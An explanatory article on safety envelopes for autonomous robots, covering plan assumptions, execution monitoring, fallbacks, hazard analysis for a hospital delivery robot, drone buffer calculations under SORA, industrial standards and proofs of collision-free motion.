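# Safety envelopes for autonomous robots: setting operating bounds, monitoring assumptions and tracing failures to the design

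## Robot plans and the assumptions behind them

An autonomous robot selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Many of these robots follow a plan, which specifies the actions to carry out, their order and sometimes their timing. A program called a planner computes the plan from a planning model, a simplified description of the world and of how the robot's actions change it. The model necessarily leaves things out, and some of what it contains turns out to be wrong once the robot starts moving. For example, a door may be half shut, or the battery may drain faster than the designers expected. The plan may then fail, and in some cases the robot may injure someone or wreck itself.

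To deal with that problem, designers define a safety envelope, the set of states, operating conditions and plan parameters for which they can argue that the plan is acceptably safe to carry out. While the robot works, a program called an execution monitor compares observations with what the plan, or the argument for its safety, requires. If a requirement no longer holds, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot switches to a fallback, a response prepared in advance, such as stopping or returning to base. Engineers can later trace the alarm to the design assumption that failed. All of this depends on first working out what the plan assumes.

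### What a planner does

A planner needs a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The state is a list of facts, such as "the cup is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of picking up a cup. The cup must be on the table and within reach, and the robot's hand must be empty. Afterwards the robot is holding the cup, and the cup is no longer on the table. The planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold just before it is performed and the final state satisfies the goal.

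The facts in a planning model are coarse. For example, a planner may represent a location as "kitchen", but the navigation software needs coordinates (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025, *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*). Some models treat actions as instantaneous, while others give them durations, with conditions that must hold at the start, at the end or throughout.

A second program, the executor, sends each action in turn to the software that moves the wheels or the arm. In Oloo and colleagues' system, the robot checks an action's preconditions through its camera, acts, and then checks the effects. If a check fails, the system corrects its record of the state and the planner computes a new plan from that state, which is called replanning. This takes little computation because the planner assumes one state of the world and ignores the others that might be the true one.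 The drawback, according to Wertheim and Brafman, is that the planner selects actions on "strong, often unrealistic assumptions" and nothing in the method rewards gathering information. During execution, somebody or something has to catch what the planner ignored. A finished action sequence does not necessarily mean a finished task, so the system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) checks the final scene against the goal separately.

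The problem is about as old as robot planning. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, a Stanford Research Institute report, Munson (1971) argued that a robot must monitor whether its plan is succeeding if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Munson distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and the robot's actions from its descriptions of those actions. A plan can fail if either the model or the descriptions are inaccurate.

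Fikes (1971) described the institute's response to this problem in a companion paper, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. For each point in the plan, the executor for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms works out which facts must be true there for the remaining steps to succeed. These are the preconditions of the next action, plus anything later steps need that the next action will not bring about. Before every step, the executor looks for the latest point in the plan whose facts all hold and continues from there. If no point qualifies, it calls for a new plan.

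Fikes traced an expected run in which the robot has to push three boxes together and its model is wrong in three places. The robot bumps into a box missing from the model, adds it and tries the move again. It finds nothing where the first box should be, takes a picture and corrects the model. The box is already next to the second one, so the executor skips a push. Then the robot meets a closed door that the model listed as open, and the planner finds a route through two other doors. The robot discovers all of these errors by running into something or by failing to run into something it expected. But the executor checks its facts against the robot's model, so a false fact passes the check if nothing corrects the model.

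### An exploration robot

*Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2019) uses an example simple enough to check by hand. An exploration robot starts at location S with a full battery. It must drive to D, collect data, drive on to T and transmit the data to a control station. The drive from S to D takes at least 60 minutes, and the robot has to arrive before minute 100. The drive from D to T takes at least 120 minutes, and the robot must transmit no later than 200 minutes after collecting the data. Driving drains the battery by 0.4% a minute.

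The fastest plan is to drive to D in 60 minutes and then to T in 120. Those 180 minutes of driving use 72% of the battery and leave 28%. A looser plan allows 60 to 80 minutes for the first drive and 120 to 150 for the second. Its slowest run takes 230 minutes and leaves 8%. Both plans are valid, meaning that every action is applicable when its time comes and the plan reaches the goal. Simulating the plans in the model can confirm this. But as Cashmore and colleagues stress, validity guarantees success only if the model faithfully represents the place where the robot will carry out the plan.

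That condition requires the ground between S and T to be firm and passable at the planned speed. The durations of the two drives are independent in the model, but soft ground that slows the robot on the way to D may well slow it again on the way to T. The battery has to be full when its gauge reads full, and it has to drain at the same rate uphill and downhill, in heat and in cold. Collecting and transmitting data must take no time or energy, a simplification that Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge. The robot's position estimate has to be right, or it will collect data from somewhere other than D. Its instrument has to work. The route has to be clear of parked vehicles, and somebody at the control station has to be receiving when the robot reaches T.

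The planning model contains only part of this list. It includes the drain rate as a number, which makes the drain rate an explicit assumption. The working instrument is an implicit assumption, because the plan needs it but the model leaves it out. Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues draw this distinction in *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* for a drone that searches for a missing person by photographing an area region by region. Their explicit assumption is that when the drone requests a photograph on entering a region, the camera takes it before the drone leaves. An implicit one is that the photograph covers the whole region, which is true only while the drone's roll and pitch stay within certain bounds. If the drone banks too steeply, the photograph misses part of the ground, and the mission may fail silently because the searchers conclude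 that nobody is there.

Whether an assumption is explicit or implicit depends on the model. When an engineer adds a figure for the energy used in transmission, an implicit assumption becomes explicit. The planner can then account for that energy, although the figure may still be wrong.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Wertheim and Brafman use "monitoring" to mean sensing paired with an intended response, such as halting an action that has got stuck and replanning. For the exploration robot, a useful monitor would compare the battery gauge with the model's prediction. Suppose the gauge reads 82% after 30 minutes of driving, when the model predicts 88%. The battery is draining at 0.6% a minute, and at that rate it will be empty at about minute 167, before T. A check on whether each action had succeeded would not detect this problem, because at minute 30 the robot is still driving normally and on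 schedule.

Monitors can check before, during or after an action. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), checks beforehand help choose among candidate actions, checks during an action signal whether to stop or adjust it, and checks afterwards help explain what happened. The observations used in these checks may be unreliable. Some recent robots assess a scene with a vision-language model, which is trained to answer questions about images, and its answers can change drastically from one image to the next. An executor that replanned at every mismatch might then replan constantly. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) tries to avoid this by weighing the probability that the plan will still work.

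When an alarm is justified, the robot needs a way to respond. The drone of Zudaire and colleagues can request a new trajectory, or abort and return to its launch point. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out a more formal approach in its new, non-mandatory safety code for autonomous cargo ships, part of the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code defines a fallback state as a predefined state that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope. The designers have to set out in advance how the ship enters that state, stays in it safely and recovers from it. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time in normal operation.

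The exploration robot shows why one fallback may not be enough. Its fallback could be to return to S, but if the way back takes as long as the way out, this works only during the first 125 minutes of driving, while the robot has used no more than half its battery. From 65 minutes into the second drive, it can only continue to T or stop where it is.

### Three meanings of "envelope"

Engineers use "envelope" for limits on a robot's physical state, its operating conditions and the parameters of its plan. A safety envelope may include all three kinds of limit, but they serve different purposes.

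Limits on physical state concern the robot's condition at a given moment and stay the same whatever plan it is following. The exploration robot might have to keep its tilt below the angle at which it tips over and its battery charge above a reserve of, say, 10%.

Limits on operating conditions describe where and when the robot is supposed to work, such as on dry ground, in daylight, within a surveyed area and with no people nearby. The IMO's operational envelope consists largely of such limits. It records a ship's capabilities and limitations, including its area of operation, traffic, radio coverage and the weather it can cope with. The IMO distinguishes this envelope, which covers the whole ship, from the "operational design domain" of each system on board. If a system leaves its domain, the ship enters a degraded state, but it leaves its envelope only if the ship as a whole can no longer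 operate within its limits.

Limits on plan parameters, such as the length of each drive and the rate at which the battery drains, apply only to one plan. They define the values for which that plan still reaches its goal. Cashmore and colleagues call the complete set of these values the plan's robustness envelope and give a method for computing it. The set changes with a different plan or a later deadline, even if the robot and the ground are the same.

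A robot can be inside one of these envelopes and outside another. If the exploration robot reaches D at minute 105, upright, well charged and on dry ground, it has left the plan's envelope and lost the data, but nothing is in danger. If it starts to rain at minute 20, the robot is outside its operating conditions even if nothing else has gone wrong. The robot can also tip dangerously on a rock while exactly on schedule.

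### Failed actions, failed assumptions and unsafe states

An action fails when it does not have its intended effect. An assumption fails when something the plan relies on is false. A state is unsafe when it lies outside the physical limits the designers set. Each of these can occur without the others, but they often occur together, which makes it easy to treat them as one event.

Suppose the battery drains at 0.45% a minute instead of 0.4%. An explicit assumption of the plan is then false, but the fastest plan still gets the robot to T with 19% of its charge left, and no action fails along the way. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) point out more generally, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, that a violated assumption does not by itself compromise a mission. Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to avoid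 obstacles while inspecting a pipeline. Its safety proof assumes, among other things, that it measures the distance to an obstacle within a known error. While the detector reports no obstacle, that assumption is irrelevant, because the vehicle does not use the distance to steer. An alarm for every false assumption would therefore go off far too often. But false assumptions cannot be ignored, because they remove the guarantee even when they do no immediate harm.

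An action can fail without any assumption failing, but only in a slightly richer model. In the simple model, driving to D always ends at D, so a drive that ends anywhere else also proves an assumption false. But the designers could allow for, say, three ten-minute attempts at collecting the data. If the robot arrives at minute 60, fails on the first attempt and succeeds on the second, an action has failed but every assumption has held, because the model allowed for failed attempts.

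The robot's sensors may not show which of these has happened. If its position estimate does not match D at the end of the first drive, the wheels may have slipped, something may have blocked the way, or the estimate may be wrong. Oloo and colleagues sort such mismatches into failed execution, a changed world and perception errors, because the remedies differ. After a perception error, the robot should look again from a better angle, since replanning would replace a good plan for no reason.

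A robot can end up in an unsafe state even when all of its plan's assumptions hold. Suppose it follows the looser plan at its slowest, with 80 minutes to D and 150 to T. Every drive succeeds, the battery drains at exactly 0.4% a minute, and the robot transmits its data on time, but it finishes with 8% of its charge, below the 10% reserve. The plan does not implicitly assume that any charge above zero is safe, because it can reach its goal even if that is false. It lacks a requirement to keep the reserve, so a monitor that checks only the plan's assumptions will raise no alarm. Someone has to set the 10% minimum before a monitor can check for it.

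## Hazard analyses and standards: setting the bounds for one application

The exploration robot's 10% battery reserve was arbitrary. For a real robot, engineers have to justify such limits, and they usually start with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways the robot could hurt someone where it works. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), describes how to derive written bounds from a robot's task and surroundings. The current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026.

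A hospital delivery robot can serve as a worked example. Suppose it is a wheeled cabinet, 0.6 metres wide, that carries medicines from the pharmacy to two wards along a corridor 120 metres long and 2.4 metres wide. All figures are illustrative.

### The task and the place

The engineers first list the robot's autonomous capabilities, meaning what it does without a person. These may cover only part of the job. In one of the York examples, an office delivery robot relies on a person to load its packages safely. Staff also load the hospital robot, but it follows the route, detects obstacles, slows down, steers round them and stops on its own. It does not use lifts or push open fire doors. Each exclusion removes some hazards from the analysis, but somebody else then has to do that work.

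The next step is the operational domain model, a written description of the conditions in which the robot is meant to operate. For the corridor, it would cover the hours of operation, floor surface, lighting and everything the robot may meet, such as staff, visitors, beds, cleaning machines and patients with drip stands.

Deciding how much detail to include in the model is hard. Hawkins and colleagues point out that if a robot detects obstacles with a laser scanner, the model has to record what doors are made of, because the scanner may miss a translucent one. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, they list children and adults separately. But every added distinction multiplies the combinations that analysts have to consider. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

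The engineers then describe operating scenarios, which are sequences of events within that domain. For example, the robot and a nurse approach a blind corner from different sides, or a porter pushes a bed towards the robot where a trolley already narrows the corridor. The scenarios should include people not involved in the delivery, such as a child running out of a side room.

### Decisions that can hurt someone

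To find the hazards, the analysts break each scenario into steps and mark the points where the robot must choose what to do. For each choice, they list the options and compare the actual situation with the robot's estimate of it.

Hawkins and colleagues consider a robot with an object in its path. If the robot carries on, it hits the object, whether or not it has detected the object. Slowing down makes the collision less severe but does not prevent it. Going round the object is safe if the robot keeps its distance. Stopping avoids the collision, but the robot may then obstruct someone else. Detecting an object that isn't there can also be dangerous. For example, a driverless car that stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist may be hit from behind.

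For each hazardous scenario, the analysts record what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and its decision. One entry for the hospital would be that the robot is following its route, a person is standing in the way, and the robot keeps its speed. The analysts leave out the robot's mistaken belief because it is only one possible cause. The same entry then covers a dirty lens, a software fault and a bad decision based on a good picture. All three cases need a bound that keeps the robot from hitting people, even if the analysts thought of only one of them.

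They also consider how bad the outcome could be. According to the York guidance, a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor can make the impact faster because the wheels slip under braking.

### Four bounds for the corridor

The engineers now write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot must behave to keep these risks acceptable. It defines "sufficiently safe" and sets safety requirements for the robot as a whole. It may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter conditions that apply when something has gone wrong. For example, a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might continue at low speed until its passengers can get off safely.

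For the hospital robot, the concept could include these four bounds:

| Hazard | Measured quantity | Illustrative threshold | Assumption | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot runs into a person | Clear distance ahead, from the laser scanner | At least 1.2 m at 1 m/s | The scanner detects everyone in the path | Brake to a stop |
| The robot skids into a person on a wet floor | Deceleration during recent stops | At least 0.8 m/s² | The floor ahead is no more slippery than the floor behind | Slow to 0.5 m/s |
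| The cameras miss an obstacle in the dark | Light level and the state of the infrared camera | At least 20 lux, or a working infrared camera | The light at the sensor matches the light ahead | Creep to the nearest recess using the laser scanner, then call a porter |
| The robot blocks a bed in an emergency | Free width beside the robot | At least 1.5 m | A bed and the staff moving it fit through 1.5 m | Return to the last recess |

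The 1.2 metres consist of the robot's stopping distance plus a margin. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Braking at 1 m/s² on a dry floor takes another 0.5 metres, for a total of 0.8 metres. The remaining 0.4 metres allow for measurement errors and a small movement by the person. A full separation-distance formula would include the person's speed.

On a freshly mopped floor, the robot might decelerate at only 0.4 m/s² and need 1.55 metres to stop. If it began to react 1.2 metres from the person, it would reach them at about 0.5 m/s. At 0.8 m/s², it stops within 0.93 metres, so the distance bound depends on the grip bound. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, it needs only 0.46 metres to stop, even on the mopped floor.

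The robot measures grip only on floor it has already crossed, so the grip bound relies on a weak assumption that the floor ahead is no more slippery. A cleaner may have mopped it. The hospital could suspend deliveries during cleaning, which would narrow the operating domain. Measuring grip is still better than trying to detect every spill. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins recommend monitoring the variable that directly affects safety, such as lost friction or an obscured lens, rather than a possible cause of it, such as rain.

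The last bound exists because stopping is not always safe. When the robot keeps to one wall, it leaves 1.8 metres free. A trolley half a metre wide parked opposite reduces that to 1.3 metres, and a bed may not get through. If a person is also standing in front of the robot there, one fallback is to stop and the other is to move. The designers have to decide in advance which comes first, for instance by having the robot brake and then back out only once the way behind it is clear.

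The engineers then divide each requirement among the robot's parts. The 0.3-second reaction time might become 0.1 seconds each for the scanner, the software and the brakes. If the scanner they buy takes 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance at the grip threshold grows from 0.93 to 1.03 metres, and they have to decide whether the remaining margin is enough. Hawkins and colleagues expect such revisions and require engineers to keep each part's requirements traceable to the safe operating concept.

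How large the margin should be depends on what counts as "sufficiently safe", which this arithmetic does not settle and the York guidance takes as given. The guidance mentions a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe driverless cars should be, in which no option won a majority. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, and safer than the average driver.

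### Leaving the domain

A robot may leave its operating domain because conditions change suddenly or because it does not notice the boundary. Sometimes the boundary is vague. In one York example, a farm robot is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and the rain gradually turns to sleet.

The robot can detect the boundary only through its sensors, which are imprecise and sometimes slow, so designers often give it a simpler and stricter limit than the real one. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but is set to treat 12 km/h as its limit. Sometimes the robot has to rely on a substitute measurement. For example, a car might judge how heavily it is raining by whether its automatic wipers have switched to their fast setting.

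The hospital robot's light limit needs a similar margin. Osborne and Hawkins found that a delivery robot at their university could be effectively blind at 11 lux or less if the lighting and the infrared camera had also failed. That figure applies to one robot and its sensors, so the hospital's engineers would have to test their own. They also need to keep the robot from switching back and forth when the light hovers around the threshold, as it might when clouds pass a window. For example, the robot could slow down when the light falls below 20 lux and return to normal speed only after it has stayed above 30 lux for ten seconds.

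Handing control to a person is a common fallback, but it takes time. The York guidance cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. In that time, the hospital robot travels 35 metres at full speed. A porter who has to walk over from another ward will take longer. The robot therefore has to reach a safe position by itself before calling for help.

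The engineers define a minimum-risk strategy for operation outside the domain. Often the best strategy is to return to the domain, as an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can do by rising. A car caught in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so it needs another way to reduce the risk. In the hospital, a power cut might darken the whole corridor just as staff start moving beds. The recess is then a good place for the robot only if nobody has left a trolley in it, and the engineers should check this before they rely on the recess.

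### Buffers around a drone

Drone operators set bounds more geometrically, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS, 2024). SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted a version of it, which appears in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

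The operator first marks out the flight geography, the space the drone needs for normal flight, which British rules call the flight volume. The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that enters the contingency volume is in an abnormal situation, and the crew must bring it back or land it safely. If the drone flies beyond the contingency volume, the crew has lost control of the operation and starts emergency procedures, such as cutting the power. The drone should then come down within the ground risk buffer, a strip of ground around the contingency volume.

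EASA gives a worked example for a drone with several rotors, 1.5 metres across, that flies at 10 m/s and up to 100 metres high. The width of the contingency volume is a sum of possible errors and distances:

- 3 m for satellite positioning
- 3 m for holding position
- 1 m for the map
- 10 m for a reaction time of one second
- 5.1 m for stopping, from v²/2g with the drone tilted at 45 degrees

The total is 22.1 metres, almost half of which allows for the pilot's reaction. An automatic system that reacts faster could need less distance. A similar calculation adds 13.1 metres to the height, so the contingency volume extends up to 113.1 metres. Under the simplest rule, the width of the ground buffer is this height plus half the drone's width, or 113.85 metres. For rotor-driven drones, the operator may instead calculate how far the drone would travel as it falls, which gives a buffer of 48.77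 metres.

The choice of fallback can change the result far more than that. For a fixed-wing aircraft flying at 30 m/s, EASA calculates a buffer of 2,990 metres if the crew only switches off the power, because the aircraft can still glide. If the crew also sets the control surfaces to prevent the aircraft from gliding, 151 metres is enough.

A larger buffer may also increase the assessed risk, because SORA uses the highest population density anywhere in the flight area and its buffers. For a drone of this size, the ground risk class is 5 where fewer than 500 people live per square kilometre and 6 where the density is between 500 and 5,000. Suppose a housing estate in the higher density range begins 100 metres from the edge of the flight geography. The simple rule puts the estate inside the buffer and raises the class to 6, whereas the falling-drone calculation leaves it outside. A higher class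 can require the operator to provide more evidence, and SORA does not cover operations whose final class, after any protective measures, is above 7.

These sums need checking, which is easy to do. EASA's sample entry for an operations manual gives a contingency width of 34.5 metres for a drone flying at 10 m/s, but the inputs listed beside it add up to only 19.6 metres.

The method suits drones because operators can often choose what the drones fly over. A hospital cannot surround its robot with an empty buffer, because the people at risk share the corridor with it. Even for drones, the volumes do not cover every problem. A drone can lose engine performance in the middle of its flight geography, so the crew has to monitor more than its position.

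### What the rules require

Drone operators who apply under SORA have to put these limits in writing. In *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) asks applicants to give the coordinates and heights of their volumes and explain how they worked out the sizes. The CAA has accepted SORA as a way of complying with UK drone law since 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

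The current edition is SORA 2.5, which the EU adopted in September 2025. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) also left version 2.0 in force, so national authorities may differ in what they accept. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, required new applications to use version 2.5 from 31 March 2026.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose first part appeared in a new edition in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025) has clauses on monitoring speed limits, limiting stopping time and distance, and restricting the robot's motion with mechanical stops or software. Another clause covers speed and separation monitoring, which relates the robot's speed to its distance from people. These quantities also matter in the corridor, but the standard excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. A hospital could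 borrow ideas from it but could not treat compliance as evidence that its delivery robot is safe.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers machines both inside and outside factories. If a machine learns and acts with some autonomy, the manufacturer must design its control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Such machines therefore legally need a written envelope, but the manufacturer still has to work out the limits through a risk assessment.

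### What the analysis can miss

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. A hospital corridor is simpler, but a patient may still lie down on the floor, or a visitor may bring a balloon on a long string. If the analysts did not think of a scenario, they did not assess its risk or prepare a response. The robot may then cause harm while within all four of its bounds, and no monitor will raise an alarm.

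The York guidance recommends checking the scenarios through review by experienced people, simulation and comparison with data from robots in operation. However, reviewers may overlook the same hazards as the analysts, and a simulation contains only what somebody has put into it. Data from operation can reveal unexpected hazards, but some may be discovered only when they cause an accident. The guidance illustrates its steps with short examples and does not estimate how many hazards a competent team would still miss. A hazard analysis can therefore justify the bounds it produces, but it cannot show that they are sufficient.

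Tightening every bound soon makes a robot useless. At 0.5 m/s, the hospital robot takes four minutes to travel the corridor instead of two. If engineers raised the required passing width from 1.5 to 1.9 metres, the robot could never set out, because the corridor leaves only 1.8 metres beside the robot. With a wind limit of 12 km/h, the drone stays on the ground in steady winds of 13 or 14 km/h, which it could handle safely.

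Osborne and Hawkins argue that designers should start the domain model with broad entries, such as "moving objects" and "fixed objects", and add detail only when a safety analysis calls for it, rather than try to list everything. Each design decision, such as the choice of a camera, leads to another round of analysis. If the model classifies every conceivable object by size, colour and texture, designers may conclude that the robot has to recognise all of them, and may buy sensors and train software for distinctions that have no effect on safety. Some researchers on driverless cars use the description of the domain to limit what the safety analysis has to cover. In Osborne and Hawkins's approach, the analysis has to be complete even if the description is coarse.

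The team tried the method on the delivery robot at their university. Their first model of the building contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. They then carried out a HAZOP, a review of what would happen if each element deviated from what the designers intended. It indicated that some fixed objects might be hard to detect. After choosing the sensors, the team tested them on a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container, under different kinds of light and in darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions, so the team specified a minimum set of sensors that must be working in darkness.

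The test gave the engineers a reason for a specific bound, which a longer list of furniture would not have done. But somebody first had to suspect that a transparent container might cause trouble. Starting with broad categories lets analysts spend less time on details that do not matter and more on those that do, but it does not identify the hazards they have overlooked. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the method on only this one robot, and they acknowledge that it still has to be integrated with established safety engineering practice.

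## Proofs about motion: limits a robot can always respect

A hazard analysis can produce a sensible bound that the robot cannot keep. For example, if the bound forbids contact with people, a robot may respect it now but be moving too fast to avoid contact a second later. Engineers can rule out such cases with a mathematical proof about the robot's motion. The proof treats the safety envelope as a set of physical states. Each state includes the quantities that determine what can happen next, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.

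### States from which the robot can still stop

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its braking distance is v²/(2b), or 0.56 metres, where v is its speed and b its braking rate. If it is still moving at 1.5 m/s when it is 10 centimetres from the wall, it has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the collision. Even under full braking, it reaches the wall at about 1.4 m/s. "Not yet in collision" is therefore too weak a limit, because it allows states in which a collision is unavoidable.

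The limit should instead require a distance of at least v²/2b. A robot that meets this condition can keep meeting it by braking, because its remaining distance and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Control theorists call a set of states invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. For a robot that can choose its actions, each state in the set must have at least one available action that keeps the robot in the set.

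*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a general way to find such a set. Designers start with all the allowed states and pick an emergency manoeuvre, such as rapid braking or a swerve. For each state, they calculate how close the robot would come to the obstacle if it began the manoeuvre at once, and they keep only the states from which it would stay clear. For the wall, this gives the braking condition again. Because the result depends on the manoeuvre, the method may exclude some safe states. For example, a calculation based on braking may exclude states from which the robot could safely swerve.

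### How much distance a walking person requires

A wall stays where it is, but a person may keep walking towards the robot while it stops. Let T be the robot's reaction time and u the person's highest speed. The robot travels vT before it starts to brake and v²/2b while it brakes. Braking takes v/b seconds, so the person has T + v/b seconds in which to approach. The robot therefore needs a separation of at least

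S = vT + v²/2b + u(T + v/b)

The table applies this to a robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and reacts in 0.2 seconds, and a person who walks at 1.6 m/s. The robot brakes at 2 m/s² on the dry floor and 1 m/s² on the wet floor.

| Part of the distance | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.56 m | 1.13 m |
| Person's approach | 1.52 m in 0.95 s | 2.72 m in 1.7 s |
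| Total before allowances | about 2.4 m | about 4.1 m |

The wet floor adds almost 1.8 metres to the distance the robot must keep from the person. The robot's longer braking distance accounts for less than a third of that. The rest is the distance the person walks during the extra 0.75 seconds the robot takes to stop. If the robot kept only 2.4 metres away on the wet floor and the person walked straight on, they would collide while the robot was still moving at about 0.9 m/s.

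The hospital delivery robot's bound of 1.2 metres left out the person's approach. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the full formula gives 2.9 metres. The walking speed the robot has to allow for comes from the hazard analysis. Designers can also use the formula to find a safe speed for a given detection range. If the robot in the table can detect people only up to 2.4 metres away, it has to slow to about 0.9 m/s on the wet floor.

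Designers of industrial robots use much the same sum. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its formula for the "protective separation distance":

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the person's approach, Sr is the robot's movement before braking and Ss is its stopping distance. These terms match the three parts in the table. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. In February 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, which has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

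If the robot cannot measure how fast a person is moving, its designers have to assume a speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives this speed as 1.6 m/s when the person is more than half a metre away and 2 m/s at closer range. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) used allowances of 0.1 metres for C, 0.1 metres for the person's position and a tenth of a millimetre for the position of the robot arm. With these values, the distances in the table grow to about 2.6 and 4.3 metres.

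Designers can add a position error directly to the total, but an error in the robot's measured speed affects several terms. If the robot measures its speed as 1.5 m/s but is moving at 1.6 m/s, it needs another 0.18 metres, because it travels further and the person has more time to approach.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

The calculation above covers a single stop along a straight line, but a real robot steers, speeds up and makes a new decision many times a second. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a similar limit for a robot that drives along curves among moving obstacles. They checked the proof with KeYmaera, a program that verifies each logical step.

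In their model, the robot may always brake. It may choose a new curve and accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds a threshold. It then moves for at most one control cycle before it decides again. Obstacles may move in any direction at any speed up to a maximum, and may change course at any time. The proof shows that a safe condition holds at the start and that every possible cycle preserves it, so the condition holds however long the robot drives. The speed, braking rate and cycle time appear as symbols, so one proof covers every combination of their values, each of which would need its own test.

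If the robot does not accelerate during a cycle, the threshold equals S. If it can accelerate at 1 m/s² throughout the 0.2 seconds, the dry-floor distance rises from 2.4 to 2.7 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues proved a property called passive safety, which means that the robot never runs into anyone, but someone may still run into the robot once it has stopped. A stronger guarantee would require further assumptions about people. An envelope that required 2.4 metres of separation at all times would not be invariant, because a person can walk up to a stationary robot. The required distance therefore shrinks as the robot slows and reaches zero when it stops.

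Passive safety still permits the robot to stop directly in front of a moving bed. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that leaves others enough room to stop. Suppose a porter pushes the bed at 1.6 m/s, takes a second to react and can slow it at 1 m/s². The bed needs 2.9 metres to stop, which raises the dry-floor separation to 5.3 metres. This version adds the porter's reaction time and the bed's braking rate to the assumptions.

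A robot that never moves satisfies all of these safety conditions, so Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that their robot can make progress. For instance, it can reach a waypoint and get across an intersection while an obstacle is crossing. The intersection proof assumes that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed, since an obstacle that stopped there could block the robot forever.

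### Correcting one command at a time

Inside an invariant set, a safe action always exists, but the planner may choose a different one. Designers can add a program that checks each command and changes it if necessary. One common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The program accepts a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

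Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall quickly while the robot is far from the edge, but only slowly near the edge and not at all once the robot reaches it.

Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall and must stay at least half a metre away. Assume for now that it can change its speed instantly. Then h is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 metres, and it falls at the robot's approach speed. If α(h) = h, with h in metres and speeds in metres per second, the approach speed may not exceed h. The robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 metres from the wall and up to 0.5 m/s at one metre, and it must stop at half a metre. At one metre, the program reduces a planner's request for 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s but leaves a request for 0.3 m/s unchanged.

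In Ames and colleagues' version, the program solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. They contrast this with older methods that did not let h decrease at any point in the set. Under such a rule, the robot could not move towards the wall even from ten metres away.

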